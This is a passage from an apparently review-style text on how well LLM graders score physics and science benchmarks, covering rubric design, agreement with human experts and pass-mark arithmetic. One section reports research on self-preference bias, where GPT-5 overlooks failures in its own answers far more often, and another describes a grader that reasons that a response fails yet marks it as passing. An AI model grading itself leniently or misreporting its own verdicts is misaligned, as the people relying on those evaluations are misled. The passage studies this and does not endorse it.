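|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mistake | 1.6 m | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Two mistakes that cancel | 3.2 m | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The grader checks both the final answer and the steps, and the higher of the two scores counts. The steps can therefore raise a score but never lower it, so a solution with more wrong physics can outscore one with less. The grader's mistakes also tend to push scores up, because a check that is too generous can set the final score, whereas if one check is too harsh, the other may make up for it. Six of the 13 exams have no official marking scheme, so only the answers count for those.

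To test the grader, a human expert marked one attempt by each of two models at the theory exam of the 2024 International Physics Olympiad (IPhO).

| Solver | Human expert | Gemini 2.5 Flash, steps | GPT-4o, steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8 | 24.6 | 18.9 | 18.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.7 | 18.3 | 14.3 | 12.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's step totals were within 0.4 points of the expert's, but its scores on the six parts of the exam were off by 0.5 points on average. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.6 points too many on one part and 1 point too few on another, and most of these errors cancelled in the total. The expert's marks can be used to check only the step score, while the benchmark publishes the higher of its two scores. Taking the higher score on each part would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's total from 24.6 to 25.1. That is still close to the expert's mark,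 but two exam attempts are very little evidence for a benchmark of this size.

The table shows how much the scores depend on the grader. If GPT-4o had marked the steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have fallen below the benchmark's gold threshold of 20.8 points.

### Calibrating a grader on medallists' marks

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger human check for *ScienceArena*, a benchmark of 13 competitions in physics, chemistry and biology. They had olympiad gold medallists mark five models' answers to the 2025 IPhO and its chemistry counterpart, the IChO, then adjusted an automated grader to match the medallists' marks. Two medallists marked each subject jointly, so the study did not measure how much their marks would have differed if they had worked independently.

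The grader receives the official solution and rubric, and returns a score for each criterion with the evidence for it. The medallists' comments influenced its instructions. In one mechanics problem, the medallists gave GPT-5 zero on two one-point items despite its detailed equations, because it had missed a constraint on the total force and analysed the wrong situation. In chemistry, they gave no credit for descriptions too vague to identify a single molecule. The grader must therefore score only explicit claims, and it may give credit for work based on an earlier error only if the solver committed to a definite intermediate result.

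With this setup, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro both came within one point of the total the medallists gave each model, on a physics exam worth 30 points and a chemistry exam worth 60. On single physics items, their scores differed from the medallists' by about 0.07 points on average. Each model answered 40 items, so the errors on one model's exam add up to between 2.6 and 2.8 points if their direction is ignored. Well over half of this must have cancelled for the totals to stay within one point. Zhao and colleagues rightly point out that cancellation can't be the whole explanation, since the graders' scores for single physics items correlated with the medallists' at 0.83.

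A more serious weakness is that they measured agreement on the same answers they had used to adjust the grader. The grader reached the one-point level only after they added the experts' reasons to its input and wrote rules for known problem cases. As with Chen and Wan's rewritten rubrics, it may do worse on new answers.

Totals can also hide grading errors on particular kinds of question. Of 50 chemistry answers about molecular structure, four graders scored 5, 8, 9 and 21, respectively, at least half a point too high.

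### Three graders without an official scheme

*PhysElite* has no official marking schemes for a grader to follow. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PHYSELITE*, collected 11,586 problems from the training materials of Chinese olympiad students, each with a worked solution. They score the final answer and the reasoning separately, so a lucky answer can't erase a bad derivation as it can in HiPhO. For the process score, a grader divides the model's solution into n key steps and gives each one a grade gᵢ of 1, 0.5 or 0:

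process score = Σgᵢ / n

Solvers can use any valid method without losing credit, but the score depends on how finely the grader divides the solution. If the first half is right and the second half is wrong, a grader who splits each half into two steps gives a score of 2/4 = 0.5. If the grader instead splits the correct half into six steps and leaves the wrong half at two, the same solution gets 6/8 = 0.75. An official scheme avoids this by fixing in advance what each part of the solution is worth.

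Three models grade every solution (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro), and the benchmark uses their average. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each of k graders has errors with standard deviation σ, and any two graders' errors correlate at ρ, the average has an error of

σ × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

If each grader's error has standard deviation σ, the error of a three-grader average has standard deviation 0.58σ when the errors are independent, but 0.82σ when the correlation ρ between each pair is 0.5. Xu and colleagues report the panel's error against human marks but not each grader's, so it isn't clear how much the second and third graders improve accuracy. Close agreement among the graders also doesn't guarantee that their marks match human marks.

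The three graders are also among the 18 models in the ranking. Grok 4.2 got the most final answers right, 33.7% against 28.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude had the highest process score, 49.6 out of 100 against Grok's 47.6. Claude's reasoning may have been better up to the point where it went wrong. The graders may also have scored Claude's writing style more highly, or Claude may have scored its own solutions too highly. The researchers left out the grader from the same family as the solver in a smaller experiment with calculation tools, but not in the main ranking.

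Their human check covers 800 solutions. The panel's mean absolute error (MAE) was between 0.06 and 0.13 depending on the subject, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the errors were random, an MAE of 0.09 would hardly affect the ranking. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.11 per solution, which shrinks to 0.001 when averaged over 11,586 problems, so Claude's lead of 0.02 would be far too large to be noise. But a bias of 0.02 towards one model would not shrink, and it could easily go unnoticed within an MAE of 0.09. For a benchmark this large, the average bias for each solver would be more useful than the MAE.

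One disagreement between GPT-5.2 and a human expert, like the dispute over missing justifications among the physics teaching assistants, was about how much a solver has to write down rather than the physics itself. A model had to find the entropy change when two identical balls, at temperatures T₀ and 2T₀, come into thermal contact. It correctly answered mc ln(9/8), using ΔS = mc ln(T_f/T_i) for each ball. GPT-5.2 gave that step half credit because the solution did not explain the reversible path behind the formula. The human expert gave full credit, reasoning that the formula already follows from such a path.

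### Why the agreement figures are hard to compare

| Source | Two humans | Two automated graders | Automated grader and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tschisgale and colleagues | Average gap of 4.5–15.2% per problem | – | – |
| Yu and colleagues (HiPhO) | – | Totals 4.0 and 5.7 points apart, out of about 30 | Totals 0.2 and 0.4 points apart; parts 0.5 points apart on average |
| Zhao and colleagues | – | Average gap of 9% per item; correlation 0.91 | Totals within one point; average gap of 8–14% per item; correlation 0.83–0.91 |
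| Xu and colleagues | "Agreement" of 0.95 | "Agreement" of 0.81–0.87 | Average gap of 6–13% by subject |

Only PhysElite has an entry in all three columns, but its last entry uses a different measure. Its human experts agreed at a rate of 0.95 and its graders at 0.81 to 0.87, so the humans were more consistent on this measure. But there is no agreement rate between the panel and the humans, and no MAE between the two humans, so we can't tell whether the panel is as close to an expert as a second expert would be. The 0.95 rate doesn't imply an average gap of 5%, because an agreement rate may count near misses as either failures or successes.

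The percentages in different rows are also for items of different sizes. The German markers' gaps are for whole problems worth 4 to 14 points, where errors on separate criteria can partly cancel, while ScienceArena's physics items are worth 0.75 points on average. Other things being equal, a 9% gap therefore indicates better agreement on these small items than on whole problems.

The gap between graders in the HiPhO row is so large partly because one of them was GPT-4o, which Yu and colleagues included as an example of a weaker grader. Both ScienceArena graders are Gemini models, which may make them agree more than unrelated models would.

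### What one point is worth

In ScienceArena's results for the 2025 IPhO, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.1 points out of 30, above the gold line of 23.4. The medallists awarded that score themselves. An automated grader accurate to within one point could have returned a score from 23.1 to 25.1, and at the lower end the model would have won silver. The margin was smaller in chemistry, where the model scored 36.71 and the gold line was 36.6. One-point accuracy is enough to show that a model is near gold-medal level, but not to determine whether it earned gold when the margin is this small.

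The cutoff for gold matters even more. HiPhO sets it at 19.7 points for the same exam, the lowest theory score of any human gold medallist. That is 3.7 points below ScienceArena's cutoff, which also comes from the official theory results but seems closer to a typical gold medallist's score, since 21 of the 37 winners scored above 22.7. With the 21.8 points that the medallists gave it, GPT-5 gets silver by ScienceArena's cutoff and gold by HiPhO's. Neither is the actual medal cutoff, because medals also depend on a 20-point experimental exam, which the models didn't take.

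Random variation in a model's solutions can affect its score as much as grading error does. In repeated runs on the 2026 IPhO, Claude Opus 4.7's total varied by up to 2.5 points, although some of that variation came from the grader. HiPhO reduces this problem by averaging the scores from eight attempts.

### Solutions close to full marks

The five models that ScienceArena used for calibration were already old when the benchmark appeared. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost almost six points on the physics exam. A grader that gave every solution full marks would have been at least that far off for all five, so coming within one point required distinguishing good work from bad.

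This is no longer true of newer models. On the 2026 IPhO, six of the 14 models in the main ranking scored exactly 29.75 out of 30. A grader that gave every solution full marks would differ from those scores by only 0.25 points. Agreement to within one point would therefore be almost no evidence that a grader can find the remaining mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues had six graders mark the same set of answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash, three times each. The table shows the average totals.

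| Grader | Physics, out of 30 | Chemistry, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.75 | 56.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.1 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.75 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.25 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 27.75 | 54.4 |

The physics totals differ by two points, or 7% of the exam, which may seem acceptable. But the most lenient grader took off 0.25 points and the strictest took off 2.25, nine times as many. For solutions this good, the points lost are the only information that could separate one model from another, and the graders don't agree on them. (The last two graders read a text version of the problems in place of the original page images, which may explain some of the difference.)

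Gemini 3.5 Flash received the highest physics score, but it graded its own answers and is the benchmark's only grader for the 2026 exams. It doesn't seem to favour itself consistently, since three other graders gave its chemistry answers higher marks than it did. Still, a different grader might break the six-way tie at 29.75.

A calibration on weaker models may not carry over. Weak solutions often contain errors that are easy to see, such as a missing part or a wrong principle. A strong model's remaining mistakes are more likely to be an unjustified step or a missed condition in a solution that otherwise reads well. GPT-5.5 may also give such solutions too much credit, as it did when Indian students submitted work that merely looked plausible. The grader has also changed somewhat since the researchers compared it with the medallists. For the 2026 exams, it receives the original page images,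 and its replies are checked more strictly.

Alternatively, the calibration may carry over well, since newer models often give the expected answer by a standard route, which is easy to mark. Only human marks for the new answers could settle this, and the medallists marked only the 2025 exams. Zhao and colleagues recommend expert spot checks on each additional contest when the comparison matters. The most informative items to check would be those on which the graders disagree, along with a sample of those that all of them gave full marks.

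### Rubrics written by a model

HiPhO and ScienceArena depend on marking schemes that olympiad organisers have written, but many competitions publish only solutions. *Trojsten Benchmark* (Zahradník and Šuppa, 2025) used GPT-4 to turn the reference solutions to Slovak competition problems into ten-point rubrics and then to grade with them. The benchmark has 1,108 problems, 479 of them in physics. Five university students with experience of marking these competitions checked samples of the rubrics and grades.

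| What GPT-4's marks were compared with | Average gap, out of 10 | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks for model solutions, using GPT-4's rubric | 1.05 | +0.9 |
| Human marks for the same solutions, without the rubric | 1.87 | +1.1 |
| Original competition marks for 50 student solutions | 2.2 | +1.1 |

The first row is the paper's main result, although the abstract describes the scale as five points. It shows how well GPT-4 applied a rubric that the human markers also had to use. About 93% of the error came from marks that were too high. Because GPT-4 and the human markers followed the same rubric, comparing their marks can't reveal whether the rubric rewards the wrong things.

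The second row is a test of the rubric and the grading together, and the gap is almost twice as large. Some of the increase may come from the humans being less consistent without a shared rubric, since their kappa was only 0.35. The last row is closest to real use and has the largest gap.

GPT-4 gave the reference solutions an average of 9.6 points out of 10, but this is a weak test because it had written the rubrics from those same solutions. A correct solution that uses a different method is a harder test. One of GPT-4's rubrics, for a problem about T-shirts in boxes, has ten items worth one point each. The first two are for defining variables, and the rest follow the reference solution equation by equation. A student who found a shorter proof might earn very few points, and one who only defined the variables would earn two.

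The human markers nevertheless liked most of the rubrics, rating them 3.98 out of 5 on average, with a kappa of just 0.24 between raters. They also found a good many faults:

- 45.2% had minor errors, such as an equation copied incorrectly.
- 9.7% expected students to include several alternative methods when one would have been enough.
- 6.5% gave no credit for other correct solutions.
- 6.5% were so broad that incomplete or wrong solutions could score highly.

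An expert can easily correct a copied equation, but the other faults concern what counts as a good solution, and fixing them takes the same judgement as writing a rubric from scratch.

The scores also depend on which model applies the rubric. For one set of GPT-4o's physics solutions, GPT-4 gave an average of 6.20 points and Meta's open model Llama 3 gave 4.92. The two graders' marks for individual solutions correlated at 0.78, so they ranked the solutions broadly similarly. A benchmark can therefore use a single fixed grader to compare solvers, but a score of 6.20 isn't necessarily what a Slovak examiner would give.

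GPT-4 is old, and a current model would probably copy equations correctly and recognise more alternative solutions. It would still have to decide how many marks each step is worth, and the newer models in *RubricBench* missed many of the criteria that people had written. On this evidence, a model-written rubric is a useful draft for an expert to correct, but it can't yet replace an official marking scheme. ScienceArena likewise treats its grader as a substitute for medallists only when the grader has an official solution and rubric.

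## FrontierScience-Research: a ten-point rubric applied by a model

Olympiad organisers can write a marking scheme around a known solution that most strong students will follow. Research problems are more open, so a specialist in the field has to decide what a good answer must contain. Scientists wrote both the problems and the rubrics for FrontierScience-Research, an OpenAI benchmark. Its 60 public tasks are divided equally between physics, chemistry and biology, and each has a ten-point rubric. OpenAI's GPT-5 grades the solutions, and a solution counts as successful if it earns at least seven points.

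### How scientists wrote and reviewed the tasks

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, each wrote self-contained problems in their own field, along with solutions that would earn full marks. At least two other experts reviewed each task, and if the writer and a reviewer could not agree, they dropped it. A final review reduced more than 200 tasks to the 60 public ones. OpenAI keeps the others private to detect whether a model has seen the public tasks in training.

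Writers were instructed to make rubric items independent and to give each a specific pass-or-fail condition, such as "Writes the following equation X". They also tested draft tasks on OpenAI's internal models and discarded or substantially changed any task on which a model scored highly.

Wang and colleagues say the tasks take a researcher at least three to five hours to complete, while the instructions to writers give three to five hours as the time to draft one. Nobody has measured either time, because no experts have taken the benchmark. The pass mark of seven is therefore the writers' judgement of what makes a successful solution, and nobody knows how often a specialist would reach it.

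### A plasma physics rubric, item by item

One published task is about a plasma, a gas of free electrons and ions, in a magnetic field. The electrons have different temperatures along and across the field. They circle the field lines at a frequency Ω, and waves called Bernstein modes can cross the field at frequencies near multiples of Ω, the harmonics. The solver has to find the dispersion relation, which links a wave's frequency to its wavelength, using only the first two harmonics, then recover the relation for a cold plasma and the first correction for temperature. Several rubric items also cover instability, in which a wave grows by itself.

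| Item | Points | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Series for the dielectric function (the plasma's response to an electric field), with one term per harmonic | 2 | Reasoning step |
| Keeps only the first two harmonics | 1 | Following an instruction |
| Dispersion relation at any temperature | 1 | Result |
| The same relation in the cold limit | 1 | Result |
| Frequency of the first-harmonic wave, with its thermal correction | 1 | Result |
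| General formula for the imaginary part of the dielectric function | 1 | Reasoning step |
| The same formula for two harmonics | 1 | Reasoning step |
| Recognises that a negative imaginary part drives instability | 0.5 | Mention of an idea |
| Condition for instability | 1.5 | Result |

(The 2 for the series is what remains of the ten points after the other eight items.)

The rubric gives 4.5 points for results and 4 for reasoning steps. The other 1.5 points are much easier to earn. One point is for using two harmonics, which the task specifies, and a single sentence about the sign of the imaginary part earns the half point. A solver who earns both needs only 5.5 of the remaining 8.5 points to pass.

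The reasoning steps are all intermediate formulas. A grader can award the points by finding the right expression on the page, whether the solver derived it or remembered it from a textbook. None of the nine items gives credit for explaining why a step is valid. The item on instability uses the verb "derives", which might require some working, but the only evidence the item specifies is the final inequality. Items like these are easy to check, which is probably why the writers had to phrase them this way. As a result, the rubric measures whether a solver reached the right intermediate results, which is useful but weaker evidence of good reasoning than the explanations the Minnesota raters looked for.

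The items aren't independent either. With two harmonics, setting the dielectric function to zero gives an equation of the form

1 = a/(x − 1) + b/(x − 4)

where x = (ω/Ω)², ω is the wave's frequency, and a and b depend on the plasma's density and temperature. Multiplying out gives a quadratic in x, whose solution is the dispersion relation. Anyone who gets that far has necessarily kept two harmonics, so the point for doing so comes free with the next one. In a cold plasma b vanishes, which leaves the wave at x = 1 + a.

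Suppose a solver drops a factor of 2 in the series but makes no other mistake. Both a and b are then half their correct size, which makes the dispersion relation, the cold limit and the thermal correction wrong. Under a literal reading of the rubric, the solver loses 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 points and fails. A marker who treated the later results as carried-forward errors would take off only 2 points and pass the solution with 8. The rubric has no rule for carried-forward errors, so two careful graders who agree on the physics could differ by three points.

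### Half points for mentioning the right thing

Other rubrics allow partial credit within an item instead of grading it pass-or-fail. One chemistry task is about how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a phthalocyanine, a ring-shaped dye molecule, affects its properties. Its rubric, published with OpenAI's launch announcement, *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), has three levels for each item. For example, on the item about how the ring forms, a solver earns 1 point for explaining how a thiolate helps join the units and how the size of the positive ion affects what forms. A solver who "mentions" the thiolate process without explaining what controls it gets 0.5.

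If all ten points on a rubric came from one-point items like these, a solver could explain four of them properly, mention the right topic in the other six for half a point each, and pass with 4 + 3 = 7 points. A model that knows the field's vocabulary would earn the six half points much more easily than the four full ones.

OpenAI's own sample response shows how little a half point can require. The rubric gives the full point on nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique that reveals the magnetic surroundings of atoms, for explaining that shifted signals show a ring with 16 π electrons to be antiaromatic and contrasting it with a 17-electron ring. The response describes in general terms how such signals change when a ring gains or loses aromaticity, and discusses rings with 20 or 22 electrons. It still gets 0.5, next to the word "Pass".

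Some items have parts instead of levels. In a rubric about a conducting polymer, several points are split into halves for two claims, and another is split into thirds. A physics rubric quoted in Inspect Evals' *FrontierScience*, an independent implementation of the benchmark, gives half a point to a solver who "states" that two parts of a measurement are weakly coupled. Each part of an item like this can have its own condition and be marked pass or fail. The three-level items require the grader to judge how good an explanation is, and human graders have the most trouble agreeing on that.

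Models did best on chemistry at launch, followed by biology and then physics. They may know more chemistry, but some of the difference could come from how the rubric writers in each subject assigned points. The published physics rubric gives points for exact formulas, while the chemistry ones give them mostly for explanations.

### What OpenAI has published about the grader

GPT-5, at its "high" reasoning setting, receives the problem, the rubric and the solution. The prompt requires an explanation of every item and then a single total. If the rubric conflicts with the grader's own judgement of the science, the grader must "treat the rubric as the gold standard". The Durham experiment with false solutions showed how much damage a wrong reference can do even without such an instruction. Here, if a rubric contained one wrong coefficient, every correct solver would lose the point.

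In their list of criteria for the tasks, Wang and colleagues state that model judgements "did not meaningfully differ" from human judgements. The writers' guidelines add that the two should not differ by more than 0.5 points overall. The paper gives no agreement figures to support either statement. It doesn't report how many solutions people graded, how many people graded each one, the average difference between their marks and GPT-5's, or how often GPT-5 and the human graders disagreed about whether a solution passed. These figures are also missing from the launch announcement and Inspect Evals' documentation, and no later study seems to have supplied them.

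The half-point guideline was an instruction to people who were still revising their rubrics, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 grades new solutions that closely. If it did, only solutions that deserved between 6.5 and 7.5 points could get the wrong verdict. But a writer who found a two-point gap could have reworded an item until the gap closed, as Chen and Wan did, which would show only that the final wording suited the answers at hand. Zhao and colleagues at least published how close their grader came to the medallists' scores after a similar adjustment.

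*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a later benchmark that tests AI agents on physics research, included such a check. Five experts reviewed grading decisions from all 50 cases. They agreed with the automated grader on 81.8% of 192 decisions, and on 60 of 79 (75.9%) for requirements essential to the task. The researchers deliberately chose consequential decisions, so agreement on a random sample might be higher. The study does not show how often two experts would agree with each other.

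These figures can't be transferred to GPT-5 and FrontierScience, but they help to show how item errors would affect a ten-point total. Suppose a grader gets each item wrong with probability 0.18, independently of the others. If the rubric has n equal items,

standard deviation of the total = 10 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / n)

which is 1.2 points for ten items. Inspect Evals notes that some rubrics have only three items, and for those it would be 2.2 points. In that case a single wrong decision moves the total by more than three points.

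### What a pass mark does to grading errors

An error of one point out of ten may sound tolerable, and it often is if the benchmark reports average scores. With a pass mark, a small error can change a solution's result from 0 to 1. If a solution deserves T points and the grader's errors follow a normal distribution with mean b and standard deviation σ, then

probability of passing = 1 − Φ((7 − T − b)/σ)

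where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the results for σ = 1. (Real totals move in steps, often of half a point, so the figures are approximate.)

| Points deserved | Passes with an unbiased grader | Passes if the grader is half a point too lenient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 7% |
| 6 | 16% | 31% |
| 7 | 50% | 69% |
| 8 | 84% | 93% |

A half-point bias almost doubles the chance that a solution worth 6 will pass.

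The effect on the whole benchmark depends on how many solutions are near the pass mark. For example, a model whose solutions deserve 4 points on 30 tasks, 6 points on 15 and 8 points on the other 15 has a true success rate of 25%. An unbiased grader with σ = 1 would still report about 25%, because the undeserved passes and undeserved failures balance here. A grader that was half a point too lenient would report 31%, and one that was half a point too harsh would report 19%. The lenient grader would raise the model's average score by about a tenth, from 5.5 to 6, but its number of successes by about a quarter.

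If nearly all the failed solutions deserved 2 points or fewer, the grader could hardly pass any of them by mistake. OpenAI hasn't published the distribution of scores, which would show whether they did. Inspect Evals reports that GPT-5.2 earned an average of 27.3% of the available points on 15 tasks, and describes this as close to the 25.2% in OpenAI's paper. But OpenAI's figure is the share of solutions that earned at least seven points. An average of 2.73 points out of ten is compatible with any success rate from zero to 39%, so the similarity of the two percentages confirms very little.

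### Why thirty trials do not remove bias

Wang and colleagues averaged the results of 30 independent trials per model, or 1,800 graded solutions. If a model's success rate is 25%, chance variation between trials contributes a standard error of at most one percentage point to the average, so 30 trials are plenty for that purpose. More trials would make the average more precise but would not correct the error from a grader that is consistently half a point too lenient.

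The order of the calculation also matters. Suppose every attempt at a task deserves 6 points and the grader is unbiased with σ = 1. The average of the 30 scores would be close to 6, with a standard deviation of 0.18, and the task would clearly be failed. OpenAI instead applies the pass mark to each attempt and then averages the verdicts, which gives a success rate of about 16%. Averaging the verdicts does not remove the grading noise, because the noise has already produced some undeserved passes. Solutions that deserve 8 points produce undeserved failures in the same way, but the two kinds of error need not balance as they did in the example above.

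Repeated grading has a similar limit. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of agents working on open research problems, had two graders each mark the same work four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same rating in all four runs on 89.7% of the task-specific rubric items, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 94.9%. Of the major weaknesses that human experts raised and the rubrics covered, the grading pipeline agreed with the experts on only about 80%. The rubrics also missed the most in the papers that experts criticised most.

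### An OpenAI grader for OpenAI models

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing tasks on which OpenAI's internal models did badly probably disadvantages those models. A task that exposed a weakness of an OpenAI model was more likely to be kept than one that exposed a weakness of Claude or Gemini.

The filter may have lowered other models' scores as well. An OpenAI model could score low on a draft task because the science was hard, or because the rubric required something that a good answer didn't need. Both kinds of task would pass the filter. The expert reviewers should have caught many of the faulty rubrics, but selecting tasks with low scores tends to increase the share with faulty rubrics that the reviewers missed.

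The choice of grader could work in the opposite direction. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour their own answers when they judge one yes-or-no criterion at a time. They had 12 models grade one another, and for each grader they calculated

self-preference ratio = wrongly awarded share on its own answers / wrongly awarded share on unrelated models' answers

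where each share is taken over the criteria that the answers really failed. A grader that is lenient to everyone has a ratio of 1.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and it rated its own performance about 4 points higher than a panel of five models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 0.93, so not every grader favours itself. The panel's majority vote served as the correct answer in this test, but it could share the models' biases.

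Two other tests did not depend on a panel, because a program could check every criterion. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in an unrelated model's. This ratio compares small error rates, since GPT-5 judged 97% of all the programming criteria correctly. Still, the result is evidence that precise criteria are not enough to prevent self-preference. An exact formula in a physics rubric may leave less room for favouritism than a criterion about tone, but GPT-5 could still overlook a missing term in a derivation that resembles its own.

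Pombal and colleagues did not test FrontierScience, and nobody has published the size of either bias there. The two biases may not cancel. Dataconomy reported that, at launch, GPT-5.2 scored 25.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 17.5% and Grok 4 15.9%. In the 60-task example above, leniency of half a point towards one model would create a gap of six percentage points between two equally good models, which is most of the 7.7-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude. The selection of tasks may have made the real gap larger than the reported one.

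One launch result looks like self-preference. GPT-5, which graded all the answers, tied with the newer GPT-5.2 and beat GPT-5.1, which Wang and colleagues call surprising. GPT-5 may have been better at these tasks, or it may have graded its own solutions more leniently. Regrading the same answers with Claude and Gemini would be an inexpensive way to check. Inspect Evals plans to add grading by several models, although Pombal and colleagues found that a panel reduces self-preference without eliminating it. Even a panel that favoured no model could score them all too high, so people would still need to mark some of the answers.

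### Scores since the launch

GPT-5.2 scored 25% in December 2025. In 2026, LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research*, an online leaderboard, listed Meta's Muse Spark at 38.3%. It was the only model listed, so the page offers no comparison with other models under the same conditions.

Much of the increase from 25% to 38% is probably real, because it is larger than the half-point bias in the 60-task example would produce and models have improved a great deal in the meantime. How much of it is real depends on the grader. Inspect Evals advises using the same grader for every model in a comparison, and its own test run departed from OpenAI's practice by using GPT-5.2 to grade GPT-5.2. A newer grader might follow the rubrics more accurately and still give a lower score than GPT-5 would, because it refuses half points for a passing mention.

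## An experiment in which automated graders agreed more with each other but not with people

When several automated graders mark the same solution, researchers usually combine their marks, as PhysElite does by averaging three. Disagreement among the graders may also show where a rubric is unclear. If rewriting the unclear parts made the graders agree more with human markers as well as with each other, anyone could improve a rubric without paying for human marks.

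Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, directly tested whether more agreement among graders brings more agreement with people. They fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the evaluation began. The graders scored news summaries, medical conversations and dialogue, but no physics.

### Finding and rewriting the contested clauses

| Material | Items | What the graders scored | Human labels |
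|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | 400 | Coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, each from 1 to 5 | Average of three experts |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 1,000 | Whether a response meets one criterion | Majority of physicians |
| Dialogue (USR Topical-Chat) | 360 | Six qualities, on scales of two, three or five levels | Average of three annotators |

The five graders were three Claude models of different sizes and two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. The procedure has four steps:

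1. Claude Opus 5.5 splits the rubrics for summaries and dialogue into clauses that a grader can judge separately. With the 34 existing medical criteria, this made 75 clauses.
2. On a fifth of the material, each grader marks every clause as pass, fail or not applicable, and gives its reasons.
3. For each clause, a program counts how often the ten possible pairs of graders gave different verdicts. It selects the most contested clauses for each quality, up to five and never more than half.
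4. Opus 5.5 rewrites each selected clause once, after seeing the cases that split the graders and the graders' reasons. Where the data allow, the new clause comes with examples of a clear pass and a clear fail.

None of these steps uses human labels. The graders then scored the remaining four fifths of the material with the original rubric, the rewritten one and a control. The rewritten rubric and the control each changed 23 clauses. For the control, a program picked the clauses at random from those the procedure had not selected, and Opus 5.5 rewrote them under the same instructions. Without this control, a gain might only mean that longer explanations and examples help in general.

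### Krippendorff's alpha

Han and Kim measured agreement among the graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of graders and tolerates missing scores:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two graders' scores for the same response, and Dₑ is the average distance between two scores drawn at random from the whole pool. On a yes-or-no item the distance is 0 or 1, and on an ordered scale it grows with the gap between the scores. As with kappa, a value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

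Suppose five graders judge 100 responses on a yes-or-no item. On 25 responses one grader says no and the other four say yes, and on the other 75 all five agree. When one grader dissents, four of the ten pairs of graders disagree, so Dₒ = 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. If all five say no to 15 of the other 75 responses, 20% of all verdicts are no, so Dₑ = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and α = 0.69. If they say yes to all 75, only 5% of verdicts are no, so Dₑ = 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 and α = −0.05. The graders disagree equally often in both cases, but in the second no two graders ever say no to the same response.

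### Results for summaries, medical conversations and dialogue

The table shows how agreement changed, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column compares the five graders' combined score with the human labels, using Kendall's tau for summaries, an F1 score for the medical data, and Spearman's correlation for dialogue. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that the two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

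| Material | α, rewritten minus original | α, rewritten minus control | Agreement with people, rewritten minus original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Dialogue | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

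On summaries, α rose from 0.577 to 0.646, while it was 0.572 in the control. The gain therefore came from choosing the contested clauses to rewrite, not from rewriting itself. Agreement with the experts did not detectably change.

On the other two datasets, α did not rise by the 0.05 that Han and Kim had required in advance. Two of the smaller changes have intervals that exclude zero, but neither is significant after correcting for the nine tests.

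The procedure was unlikely to raise agreement much on the medical data, because Opus 5.5 rewrote only five of the 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the responses in the test. To raise α by 0.05 overall, the new wording would have had to raise it by about 0.33 on those responses, nearly five times the gain on summaries. In the dialogue data, the graders already agreed fairly well under the original rubric, with an α of 0.659.

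### How graders can agree on the wrong reading

The graders' α can rise while their agreement with people stays the same. Suppose a physics rubric gives a point for justifying the use of energy conservation, and 30 of 100 solutions name the principle without saying why it applies. Three of the five graders award the point for naming it. The other two withhold it, as the human markers do.

A model that rewrites the clause has no human marks to go by, and might settle on "names conservation of energy". All five graders would then award the point on all 30 solutions, so α would rise. The majority verdict on these solutions would still be wrong, and the average of the five marks would go from 0.6 points too high to a full point too high. If the model settled on the other reading instead, agreement with people would rise too.

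The choice may also be biased towards the graders' habits, because Opus 5.5 sees the graders' reasons when it rewrites a clause and was one of the three Claude graders.

Graders from different companies can also make the same mistake. In a trial before the main experiment, Han and Kim used a medical criterion that fails any response that asks the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both passed a response that consisted entirely of such questions. Haiku's output included a correct explanation that the response failed the first step, followed by a verdict that it met the criterion.

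*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the scores automated graders agree on can differ from human scores. Five models and three people scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The first three columns of the table give average correlations between individual scorers.

| Quality | Two people | Two automated graders | Grader and person | Estimated correlation of shared views |
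|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality, with requirements that graders can verify | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The last column extends the formula for a noisy reference from the first section. With M for a grader's marks and H for a person's,

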